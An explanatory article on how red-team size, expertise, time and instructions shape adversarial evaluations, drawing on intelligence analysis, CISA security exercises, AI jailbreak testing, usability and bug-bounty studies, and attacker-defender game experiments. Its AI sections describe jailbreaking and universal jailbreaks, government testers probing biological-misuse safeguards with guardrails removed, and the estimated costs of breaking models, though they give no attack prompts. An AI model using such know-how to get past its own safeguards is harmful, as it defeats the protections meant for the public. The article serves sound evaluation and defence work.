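# How red-team staffing and expertise affect adversarial evaluation

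## What red teams and blue teams do

A red team is a group of people who attack a target, or argue against it, to expose its weaknesses. The target can be a plan, a judgement, a computer network or an AI model. The blue team defends it. A test built around such an attack is called an adversarial evaluation, in which someone searches for failures instead of running a fixed list of cases. An adversarial evaluation of a car might involve taking it for a week and trying to make the brakes fail, whereas a mechanic doing an ordinary evaluation would work down a checklist.

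Red teaming began in the military. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017), written for Australia's defence science agency, traces it to the Cold War, when it meant looking at a situation from the "red" side, that of the adversary. The term now covers activities of very different size and purpose, and official definitions differ accordingly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) says a red team rigorously challenges an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions, and it calls a team that plays the adversary a red cell. In *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a computer security definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the red team is the group that imitates an adversary's attack, which makes it closer to the British red cell than to the British red team.

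Blue teams vary too. NIST's glossary entry for "blue team" describes defenders who resist attacks over a significant period, under rules that a neutral "white team" enforces. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), which also covers red teaming outside computer security, lists the blue team as optional. When the target is a written judgement, the red team may face only the analysts who wrote it.

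### Intelligence analysis: a counter-argument

In spring 2011 American intelligence officials were trying to decide whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, reconstruct the debate from published accounts. The head of the CIA team pursuing him put the chance as high as 95 percent. Most people in a key meeting with President Obama seemed to put it at about 80 percent, and one senior official said 60. The lowest figure, 30 or 40 percent depending on the account, came from a red team playing devil's advocate, which was assigned to question the evidence whatever its members privately believed.

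This red team's counter-argument was a sceptical reading of evidence that the other participants had probably also seen, summarised as a low probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this estimate deserved less weight than the others because the team had orders to slant it. They average the four estimates, 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent, and get 69 percent, but without the red team's 40 the average is 78. Obama settled on roughly fifty-fifty.

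Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome cannot show that 40 percent was a poor estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser also grant that a red team will sometimes be closer to the truth than the consensus, and that its challenge can help others refine their views. They object to treating its figure as one more neutral opinion. Anyone using the 40 percent estimate needed to know the team's instructions.

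### Computer security: a breach

A security red team breaks into a system that it should not be able to enter and documents how far it got. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described two such attacks, which its red team had run at the same time against a government-services organisation and a water utility. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026), a summary for the water sector, describes the methods as nearly identical, but the defenders responded differently. At the government-services organisation, staff were struggling with thousands of routine alerts and were unsure who had authority to act. They never noticed the intrusion and learned of it only when CISA told them (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). At the utility, three employees clicked on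 malicious links, and the blue team cut the affected machines off the network within 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

The utility would have had a very good result if the exercise had ended there, but CISA went on. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the utility's own IT staff then ran the red team's program on a chosen machine so that the attackers could continue from inside. The red team took full control of the network from there, as it had at the other organisation. At both organisations, the weaknesses were in passwords, permissions and settings that an administrator could have checked, and the red team reported no previously unknown software flaws.

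The same attackers therefore failed against the network and then succeeded after they were given a different starting position. Other exercises set different conditions. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments, the red team first imitates a hostile state over a long period without warning the defenders, partly to measure how long an intruder could stay on the network. It then works with the defenders directly.

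### AI testing: a harmful output

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces the kind of system behind modern chatbots. A model that can explain chemistry or write software for a student can, in principle, do the same for someone with bad intentions.

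Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to prevent this. Some are part of the model, which can be trained to refuse certain requests. Others surround it, such as monitoring systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI describes both kinds for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, along with stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk. On the company's own tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a method of getting past such safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests instead of only one.

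A refusal rate measures how a model handles the requests in a test set. Red teamers look for requests outside that set that produce harmful output, meaning replies the safeguards should have prevented. In the simplest case, a person types a message, reads the reply, and uses it to decide what to try next. Abusive language or dangerous medical advice may count as harmful, as well as content about weapons or hacking, depending on the purpose of the exercise.

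Getting an answer out of the model is a different job from judging whether that answer would do harm. A page of confident biology may contain errors that make it useless, and a tester who knows no biology will have trouble spotting them. Software can do some of the attacking. For Astra, OpenAI used automated red-teaming alongside human testers and re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. The adversarial part is the search for new jailbreaks, since the re-runs are close to a fixed list of cases.

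In one example of human red-teaming, OpenAI reports that a team from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, looked for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's safeguards on biological misuse. The team included people skilled in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity, and it had far more access than the public. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The team could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately.

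The blue team in this setting is the developer's staff, who build the safeguards, watch for misuse and fix the flaws testers find. For much of a session, though, the tester works directly against the model and the software around it.

### The choices behind a team

Staffing means the number of people on a team, their backgrounds and the hours they are given. Whoever sets up an exercise also decides what the team may know about the target, what it stands to gain and what it should look for. Kardos and Dexter say that the quality of the outcome depends on the quality of the planning, and they give particular attention to choosing personnel.

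The UK Ministry of Defence suggests a red team of two to 20 people, with four to eight best and six ideal, though it says there is no hard and fast rule. In its view, teams smaller than four start to lack variety of thought, while discussion in teams larger than eight becomes hard to run and individuals contribute less. The ministry has in mind a group that reasons together, and there is no obvious reason the same size should suit people attacking a chatbot separately.

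Time limits vary just as widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods and found limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. A time limit sets only an upper limit on effort (the time, attempts or money a team actually spends), and someone given two weeks may stop trying after a day.

Red team members can bring two kinds of expertise. Attack expertise is skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses in any subject. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject in which harm could occur, such as medicine or biology. A penetration tester (a professional who breaks into networks with the owner's permission) has attack expertise but may have no domain expertise, and the reverse is likely true of a virologist. AISI's team combined both kinds. The Ministry of Defence instead recommends mixing subject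 experts with intelligent outsiders who do not know the topic, reasoning that the experts can examine technical detail while the outsiders bring a fresh view. Feffer and colleagues found that some AI exercises stated no requirement for members' expertise, while others used licensed professionals or security practitioners.

Knowledge of the target is different from expertise, and an organiser can change it in an afternoon. The CISA attackers at the water utility were no more skilled after the utility gave them access. People who know a target well may also have a stake in it. According to the Ministry of Defence, external red teams have the advantage of not being invested in the plan under review, but the original planners may resent them or dismiss them as insufficiently expert.

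Red teams also differ in their incentives and instructions. Feffer and colleagues list fixed payment, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety among the incentives in use. Instructions range from finding any harmful behaviour to testing a single area such as cybersecurity. In the bin Laden case, the red team was told to be sceptical, and its probability estimate reflects that.

### When a team finds nothing

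Suppose a company hires two red teams to test the same chatbot, and one reports ten failures while the other reports none. Because the chatbot was identical, the difference must come, apart from luck, from the teams and the conditions they worked under. The second team may have had an afternoon while the first had a month, or it may have known no biology, or been told to look only at medical advice. If the company had hired only the second team, it would have a report of "no failures found" and no way of knowing that there were at least ten to find. The exercise's coverage, the share of existing weaknesses that it found, would be zero. The report's findings depend on the team as well as the system. Feffer and colleagues similarly argue that when an exercise finds few harms, the result is evidence about what the testers were told as well as about the model.

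In 2022 a CISA red team attacked a large critical-infrastructure organisation at its request (CISA, 2023). The team moved through the network undetected but failed to get into either of the two sensitive business systems it targeted. Multifactor authentication kept it out of one, and it ran out of time to carry out a workable plan for the other. Both failures would look the same in a count of breached systems, but the first is to the defenders' credit and the second mostly reflects the length of the assessment.

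Time matters at least as much with language models. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that, on the same model, a jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful categories took about ten minutes. It attributes the gap to developers' investment in protecting a few areas. A team working at that pace for one hour would find failures in the lightly protected categories and report the biological safeguards as unbroken. Those safeguards are stronger, but the team would be wrong to call them secure, because a few more hours of work would break them.

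The problem grows as safeguards improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. It also states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A team that spent the same number of hours on each of those two models could easily find several failures in the first and none in the second, even though the second could still be jailbroken.

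One remedy is to state how much effort the testers made. The research organisation FAR.AI did this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks four leading models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This result is useful for anyone worried about an attacker with a few thousand dollars, but it doesn't show what an attacker with $50,000 could do.

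## What the outcome of a red-team exercise measures

Red-team reports tend to lead with a single number, which could be any of at least five. Success per attempt is the share of tries that work. The share of attackers who succeed counts people instead of tries. Time to first success is how long a team works before an attack succeeds. The number of distinct failures counts each weakness once, even if forty successful attacks exploit it. Severity is how much harm a failure could do.

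These can point in different directions. Imagine that twenty people attack each of two chatbots for eight hours, making 50 attempts apiece, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Testers who succeeded | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Time to first success | 15 minutes | 5 hours |
| Distinct failures | 1 | 5 |
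| Worst failure | Swearing at the user | Usable help with a cyberattack |

Most developers would want to fix Chatbot B first, even though attacks on Chatbot A succeeded eight times as often per attempt and the first success came much sooner. Two people produced all 40 successes against Chatbot A by repeatedly using one flaw, and that flaw only makes it swear.

Time to first success means little without the number of people working, because twenty people working at once will usually succeed sooner than one person would. Averaging the times of those who succeeded also leaves out everyone who didn't. For chatbot A, that average would cover two people and leave out the eighteen who worked all day without succeeding.

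Severity depends on someone's judgement, and as OpenAI observed in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), people need more knowledge to judge the risk of an output as models become more capable. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports separate figures for severity, how reliably a failure recurs, and the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time. Its "coverage score" counts how many of six threat categories the attacks reached, not the share of existing weaknesses they found.

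In practice, some of these measures are correlated. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for models' mistakes, reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's average error rate and the number of clusters its failures fall into. A model that fails often probably fails in many ways, though chatbot A would be an exception.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual headline figure for AI models is the "attack success rate", a misleading name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it normally gives the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeed. A goal is a forbidden request, such as asking for help with a phishing website, and one study may allow a single attempt at each goal while another allows hundreds.

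Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an earlier comparison of two jailbreaking methods, in which one had a success rate of 89 percent and the other 31 percent. The first method produced 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second produced one. Even a request that works only one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also took 160 requests from another study and put each one 50 times to one of the safer models in that study, without a jailbreak. At least one try worked for 83 percent of the requests, whereas the original study reported 31 percent from a single try. Many of the requests were fairly innocent, such as one about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, so not all of the responses counted as successes were failures of the model.

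Rankings of attack methods can flip as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one automated method did worse than another with a single attempt per request but overtook it by 15 attempts. This happens because requests differ in how likely they are to work. If every request has a 10 percent chance, 15 attempts at each will break 79 percent of them, but if a tenth of the requests always work and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 10 percent.

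Feng and colleagues use this spread to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts is proportional to *N* raised to the power −α, where α depends on how many requests have a very low chance of working. If α is 0.4 and half the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about 20 percent would still be unbroken after 1,000. Using data from 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their method treats attempts as independent draws from the same automated process, so it poorly describes a person who reads each reply and tries something better.

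A person or program also has to judge whether each attempt worked. In *Agentic Security* (2026), an analysis of AI tools for penetration testing, the red-teaming software reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper roughly estimates that simple scorers of this kind flag 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of harmless replies. If ten of 1,000 attempts really worked, such a scorer would report about 306 successes, of which nine would be real. The share of false successes grows as real ones get rarer, so this problem most affects results for well-defended models.

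A comparison of two models can be unfair even if it uses the same scorer for both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the scorer is right 80 percent of the time on each. Because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the measured rates are 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other.

### How coverage grows with the number of testers

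A success rate, however carefully measured, leaves open how many of the target's flaws the team has found. Under some strong assumptions, a short formula gives the answer. Say that each tester finds a given flaw with probability *p*, and so misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* testers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore

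1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is the same for every flaw, this is also the coverage a team can expect. With *p* = 0.3, one tester finds 30 percent of the flaws and five find 83 percent. Returns diminish quickly, and the fifth tester adds only 7 percentage points.

Flaws are rarely equally easy to find, though. If half have *p* = 0.5 and half have *p* = 0.1, the average is still 0.3, and a single tester still finds 30 percent. But five testers find 97 percent of the easy flaws and 41 percent of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 69 percent instead of 83. Much of the extra testers' work goes into finding the easy flaws again. When flaws differ in difficulty, putting an average *p* into the formula always overstates a team's coverage.

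This affects whom to hire. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert finds each hard flaw with probability 0.4, compared with 0.1 for a generalist. If an expert replaces one of five generalists, the team's chance of missing a hard flaw is 0.9^4 × 0.6, or 0.39, so coverage of the hard flaws rises from 41 to 61 percent. Reaching 61 percent with generalists alone would take nine people, so on these flaws the expert is worth about five generalists. The expert adds almost nothing on the easy flaws, because the generalists already find nearly all of them. Whether the expert is worth the fee depends on which flaws could do serious harm.

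The formula also fails when testers miss the same flaws. Suppose everyone on a team has taken the same course, which covers 40 percent of the flaws in the target. Each tester has a 0.75 chance of finding each flaw the course covers and no chance of finding the others, so each still finds 30 percent of all flaws, as before. Five testers together find nearly everything the course covers, but coverage can't exceed 40 percent even if the team grows to five hundred. An outsider with only a 0.1 chance of finding each of the other flaws would add 6 percentage points. The team would have little reason to suspect it was missing so much, because its members would keep finding flaws their colleagues had already found, just as they would if few flaws were left.

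### What usability studies found

Researchers have tested the coverage formula most thoroughly in usability evaluation, the search for software features that confuse users or slow them down. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to eleven studies. In five, researchers watched people use the software. In the other six, evaluators checked a design against accepted principles, a method called heuristic evaluation.

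The curves mostly fitted very well, but *p* varied widely, from 0.12 to 0.58, with an average of 0.31. At the average, five people would find 84 percent of the problems, in line with a popular rule that five users are enough. They would find 47 percent at 0.12 and 99 percent at 0.58. *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, from the usability consultancy MeasuringU, adds that the rule holds only for problems that affect at least 31 percent of users on the tasks in the test.

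The evidence is also weaker because nobody knew how many problems each program really had. Fifteen people testing an office software package revealed 145 problems, of which 76 came up for only one person. The fitted curve gave an estimated total of 166, but the true figure could well be higher because so many problems appeared only once. Nielsen and Landauer thought their model tended to underestimate totals.

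*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compared how many problems evaluators with different expertise found in the same short telephone-banking dialogue, which had sixteen known problems. On average, each of the thirty-one computer science students with no usability training found 22 percent of the problems, each of the nineteen usability specialists found 41 percent, and each of the fourteen "double specialists", who also knew telephone systems, found 60 percent. When Nielsen pooled the lists of randomly chosen evaluators, two or three double specialists together found 81 to 90 percent of the problems, while it took fourteen novices to pass 75 percent.

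Five novices together found 51 percent of the sixteen problems. The coverage formula predicts 71 percent if *p* is the novices' average success rate of 0.22, and almost all of the difference arises because some problems were harder to find than others. About two-thirds of the novices noticed that an error message came far too late, but only 3 percent objected to an unnecessary keypress, and none noticed that the system switched between "press" and "enter". Applying the formula to each problem separately, using the novices' success rate for that problem, gives about 49 percent.

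The novices found 29 percent of the major problems and 15 percent of the minor ones, and the specialists also found a larger share of the major problems than of the minor ones. This pattern may not hold in red teaming of AI models, because the most dangerous subjects tend to have the strongest safeguards.

Evaluators disagree even when they examine the same material. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four people analysed the same four videotaped sessions and reported 93 problems in total. Only 20 percent of the problems appeared on all four lists, and 46 percent appeared on just one. Agreement was higher for severe problems, with 41 percent on every list and 22 percent on just one. Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, *The evaluator effect*, found the same kind of disagreement among both novice and experienced evaluators. An item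 on only one list may be a real problem the others missed or a false alarm, so a team that adds people to improve coverage also has more findings to check.

### Larger crowds

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, offer evidence about much bigger groups. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne website. The number of rewarded bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the idea that each person has slightly different skills and finds bugs that others would miss.

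This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the coverage formula, in which every extra tester adds less than the one before. The formula describes more people attacking one target, while Maillart and colleagues compared different programmes. A company with more software probably has more bugs and also attracts more researchers. Its code keeps changing, which creates new bugs to find. The study doesn't show that a company could find twice as many bugs by doubling its number of researchers.

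The rate of discovery typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch, then fell roughly in proportion to time raised to the power −0.4. When a programme was ten times as old, it received bugs at about 40 percent of its earlier rate. This decline is much slower than the formula would predict if all bugs were equally easy to find. One possible explanation is a long tail of difficult bugs.

Changes in effort can also affect the number of bugs reported. Existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones launched, apparently because researchers left for new targets where the easy bugs had not yet been found. The data do not include hours worked, so a fall in reports could mean that there were fewer bugs or that fewer people were looking. The same ambiguity applies when a red team finds far fewer problems in its second week.

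### Estimating what is left

A team can estimate how many flaws it has missed from the overlap between its members' findings. Nielsen and Landauer give a simple version for two testers. If one tester finds *F*₁ flaws on average and two together find *F*₂ different flaws, then *p*, the chance that one tester finds a given flaw, is about 2 − *F*₂/*F*₁, and the total number of flaws is about *F*₁/*p*. For example, if each tester finds 30 flaws and the two together find 51, *p* is 0.3 and the estimated total is 100. These estimates are unstable for small teams. In the usability data, their standard deviation was 21 percent of the observed total with four evaluators and 9 percent with six.

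Adding more testers will not fix a shared blind spot. Suppose the team that took the same course tests a target with 100 flaws, and the course covers only 40 of them. Each tester finds 30, and two together find 37.5 on average. The formula then gives *p* = 0.75 and a total of 40 flaws, so the team would conclude that it had nearly finished, even though it could not have found the other 60.

Ecologists have long used a similar method, capture–recapture, to estimate the number of animals they can't see. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many they catch again. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related estimator, published by Chao in 1984, to study how much a model's performance could improve with better prompting. The estimator uses the number of items seen exactly once, *f*₁, and exactly twice, *f*₂. In its usual form, the number still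 unseen is at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), though the 2026 paper gives this fraction as the total. A red team that had found 20 failures once and 10 failures twice would expect at least about 20 more. According to the paper, the estimate applies only to what the same sampling process could still find.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about the chance of a new kind of failure than about the total number of failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The classic Good–Turing method divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 12 types have appeared once each in 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance is about 1.2 percent. Li and colleagues produce an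 upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. Repeated checking can make an ordinary confidence limit invalid, because a developer who stops at a convenient moment will sometimes stop on a lucky run. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their limit was tighter than the Good–Turing limits they compared it with.

The chance of finding a new failure can be low even when testing has missed most of the flaws. If a thousand flaws each appear once in ten million sessions, the next session has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing one, and all thousand may still be there. That could be acceptable for ordinary use, but an attacker doesn't behave like a randomly chosen user and may go straight for one of the thousand. Li and colleagues can adjust for a known difference between test tasks and real ones, but nobody knows in advance what a new attacker will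 try.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *q*, this would happen with probability (1 − *q*)^300, which is 5 percent when *q* is about 1 percent and smaller when *q* is higher. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is therefore about 1 percent. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of attempts.

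A failure rate of one percent is not very reassuring for a system that faces a million attacks, since 10,000 would succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates similar limits for common safety tests. For example, finding no failures in a test with 520 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of one in 174.

A few attempts without a failure are weak evidence that a model will not fail. Five tries at the same request without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examined requests that had produced no failures in five tries, and found that some did fail when the researchers sampled more replies. The researchers retested the tenth of these requests that looked most suspicious from their wording and similarity to other requests. This caught 25 percent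 of the hidden failures they observed in one model and 19 percent in another. A random tenth would have caught about 10 percent.

The 1 percent bound also requires the 300 attempts to be independent. Suppose instead that ten people made 30 attempts each, and that whether an attempt succeeds depends only on who makes it. There are then only ten independent observations, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 26 percent on the share of similar testers who can break the model. Even if a quarter of similar testers could break it, a team of ten might include none of them.

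Most exercises probably fall somewhere in between. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.1, 300 attempts carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the bound on success per attempt rises to about 4 percent. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, and counts a hundred tries by one expert, each based on the last, as a single trial, because a second trial needs a different person or a completely fresh start.

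The 1 percent and 26 percent bounds both describe what to expect from the same kind of people under the same conditions, not from a more skilled attacker. If ten students fail to break a model, that is weak evidence about what a professional would do, and testing ten more students wouldn't strengthen it much.

Kaur suggests first testing whether the team can detect a known problem, by having it attack a reference model that has the dangerous capability. Suppose a team succeeds 90 percent of the time against such a model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, so a single failure is useful evidence of safety. For a weaker team, with success rates of 10 and 5 percent, a failure is only about 1.06 times as likely if the model is safe. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build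 such reference models, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.

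## How attackers and defenders differ in effort and strategy

The coverage formula gives each tester a fixed chance of finding a given flaw. When people defend the target, that chance also depends on what the defenders do, and each side must choose its effort without knowing the other's. Psychologists and economists study this problem with a laboratory game called the attacker–defender contest, in which one side pays to seize a resource and the other pays to keep it. The game is much simpler than a red-team exercise, but it has an exact solution, so researchers can compare what people do with what would earn them the most money.

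### The rules of the contest

De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, describe a two-player version. Each player receives the same endowment, such as €10. They decide simultaneously how much to invest, the attacker in attack and the defender in defence. Neither gets the investment back. If the attacker invested more, the attacker takes whatever the defender did not invest, leaving the defender with nothing. If the defender invested at least as much, the attack fails and both keep what they did not invest.

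If the attacker invests €4 and the defender €3, the attacker has €6 left, takes the defender's remaining €7, and finishes with €13. One more euro of defence would stop the attack and leave both players with €6.

An attacker does best by investing when the defence is weak and staying out when it is strong, while a defender does best by investing just enough to stop an attack, or nothing if no attack is coming. These aims conflict, so neither side can settle on a fixed amount. If the defender invests nothing, an attacker can invest €1 and finish with €19. The defender should therefore invest €1, the attacker should respond with €2, and so on. Once the defence reaches €5, the attacker would have to invest €6 to capture €5 and would finish with €9, which is less than the €10 from not attacking. The attacker should then stay out, but if no attack is coming, the defender is wasting money and should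 go back to investing nothing.

The solution is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other unable to gain by changing its plan. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

### A version with two choices

The reasoning is easiest to follow when each side makes one yes-or-no decision. Suppose the defender holds a target worth *V* = 10 to both sides. Attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by *c* = 3, defending reduces the defender's by *d* = 2, and an attack on a defended target always fails.

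| | Defender defends | Defender does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker attacks** | Attacker loses 3, defender keeps 8 | Attacker gains 7, defender keeps 0 |
| **Attacker stays out** | Attacker gains 0, defender keeps 8 | Attacker gains 0, defender keeps 10 |

Let *q* be the probability that the defender defends. An attack wins 10 with probability 1 − *q* and costs 3 either way, so on average it earns 10(1 − *q*) − 3. If this were positive, the attacker should always attack, and if it were negative, never. The attacker has no reason to prefer either option only when it equals zero, which happens at

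*q* = 1 − *c*/*V* = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The same reasoning gives the attacker's probability, *p*. A defender who doesn't defend loses 10 with probability *p*, while defending costs 2 for certain. The two are equally good when 10*p* = 2, so

*p* = *d*/*V* = 2/10 = 0.2.

The defender defends 70 percent of the time, and the attacker attacks 20 percent of the time. Because the target is undefended 30 percent of the time, 30 percent of attacks succeed.

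These figures follow entirely from the costs and don't show that attackers are timid. Defence is more frequent than attack only when 1 − *c*/*V* is greater than *d*/*V*, or equivalently when *c* + *d* is less than *V*. If the stake is 10, an attack costs 6 and a defence costs 5, the defender defends 40 percent of the time and the attacker attacks 50 percent of the time. In De Dreu and Gross's two-choice example, each cost is half the stake, so *c* + *d* equals *V* and each side competes half the time in equilibrium.

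In this game, making attacks more expensive can raise the share that succeed, because each side's equilibrium behaviour depends on the other side's cost. When the cost of an attack doubles from 3 to 6, the attacker still attacks 20 percent of the time, but the defender defends 40 percent of the time instead of 70. The share of attacks that succeed therefore doubles from 30 to 60 percent.

### How much individuals invest

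In the full contest, players can invest any whole number of euros up to ten. *On Being Unpredictable and Winning* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2024) gives the equilibrium for players who care only about their average earnings. In this equilibrium, the attacker invests €2.62 on average and the defender €3.38. The attacker invests nothing 40 percent of the time, and the defender 10 percent of the time. Together, these probabilities imply that the attacker should win 34 percent of rounds. The attacker ends with €10 on average, the same as from investing nothing, and the defender ends with €4.

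Real players also invest less in attack than in defence. De Dreu and Gross pooled three experiments with 85 attackers and 85 defenders, who each made 30 to 60 decisions, each against a new partner. Attackers invested in fewer rounds than defenders, but when they invested, they invested about as much. De Dreu and Gross report that defenders survived 66.4 percent of the time.

De Dreu and Gross attribute this pattern to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The attacker is trying to gain something and the defender is trying not to lose it, so the defender should try harder. The survival rate is poor evidence for this explanation, because players with no loss aversion who followed the equilibrium would survive 66 percent of the time.

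De Dreu and colleagues reanalysed nine experiments with 650 participants and found average investments of 4.40 in attack and 5.24 in defence, out of 10. Defenders therefore invested about 0.83 more than attackers, close to the equilibrium gap of 0.76. But the two sides together spent 46 percent of their money on the conflict, compared with the 30 percent predicted at equilibrium.

Loss aversion doesn't necessarily raise the equilibrium level of defence, either. Suppose the defender in the two-choice game weighs the loss of the stake at twice its value, but weighs the cost of defending at its actual value. The attacker then has to attack only 10 percent of the time, instead of 20, to make defending worthwhile. The defender still defends 70 percent of the time, because that figure depends on the attacker's costs. Loss-averse people may well defend more in practice, but only if they aren't playing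 the equilibrium.

In a commentary published with De Dreu and Gross's article, the economist Subhasish Chowdhury suggests risk aversion as a different reason for choosing defence, since defending in the article's two-choice game guarantees the same payoff whatever the attacker does. But he reports that he and his colleagues controlled for attitudes to risk in an earlier experiment and still found higher spending on defence, which he takes as support for loss aversion.

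That experiment also used a different rule for deciding who wins. In De Dreu and Gross's contest, an attacker who invests 4 always loses to a defender who invests 6. Under a lottery rule, the attacker's chance of winning is the attack investment divided by the total, so the same attacker would win 40 percent of the time. Chowdhury criticises De Dreu and Gross for leaving out the lottery version, because the two rules can produce very different results. A lottery is probably closer to red teaming, in which a small team sometimes gets lucky and a large one sometimes finds nothing. Somewhat reassuringly, defenders invested more than attackers under both rules in these experiments. But Michał Krawczyk, another economist who commented on the article, says the evidence is mixed on whether attackers hold back in similar games.

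### Timing and unpredictability

The timing of an attacker's investment may matter more than the total. De Dreu and Gross describe an experiment in which 35 attacker-defender pairs each played 40 rounds together. Attackers invested more when their opponent's defence had been low over the previous three rounds, and the attackers who did this most consistently earned the most. Defenders invested more after facing strong attacks. The theory of matching and mismatching predicts both patterns.

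Attacking also seems to take more thought. In the experiments De Dreu and Gross review, attackers took longer to decide than defenders and reported more fatigue afterwards. When researchers gave people mentally demanding tasks before the contest, attackers invested more aggressively, but defenders' behavior didn't change. If red teams are similar, a tired team might continue attacks that a rested team would drop.

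An attacker who waits for weakness can become predictable, and a defender who notices the pattern can prepare for the next attack. De Dreu and colleagues looked for such patterns in their reanalysis and found that investments varied more from round to round in attack than in defence. When partners changed every round, variation was close to the equilibrium prediction, and when partners stayed the same it was higher on both sides. Only 29 percent of five-round attack sequences and 27 percent of defence sequences followed an obvious pattern, meaning that they stayed constant, rose, fell or alternated.

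In a follow-up test, 200 online participants each saw 20 sequences of five rounds from real contests and guessed what the attacker and the defender had invested in the sixth, with a £1 bonus for correct answers. They were wrong about the attacker 75 percent of the time and about the defender 77 percent of the time. Players were still somewhat predictable, since picking at random from the eleven possible amounts would be wrong 91 percent of the time. Guesses were further off when the player's past investments had varied more, and when the player had made very large investments in some rounds but not in others.

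These very large investments, of 7 or more out of 10, can't be part of a strategy for maximising earnings. An attacker who invests all €10 can capture at most €10, and only if the defender invested nothing. Yet in the four experiments with fixed partners, 24 to 35 percent of attack investments and 33 to 39 percent of defence investments were this large. De Dreu and colleagues suggest that some attackers want to win whatever it costs.

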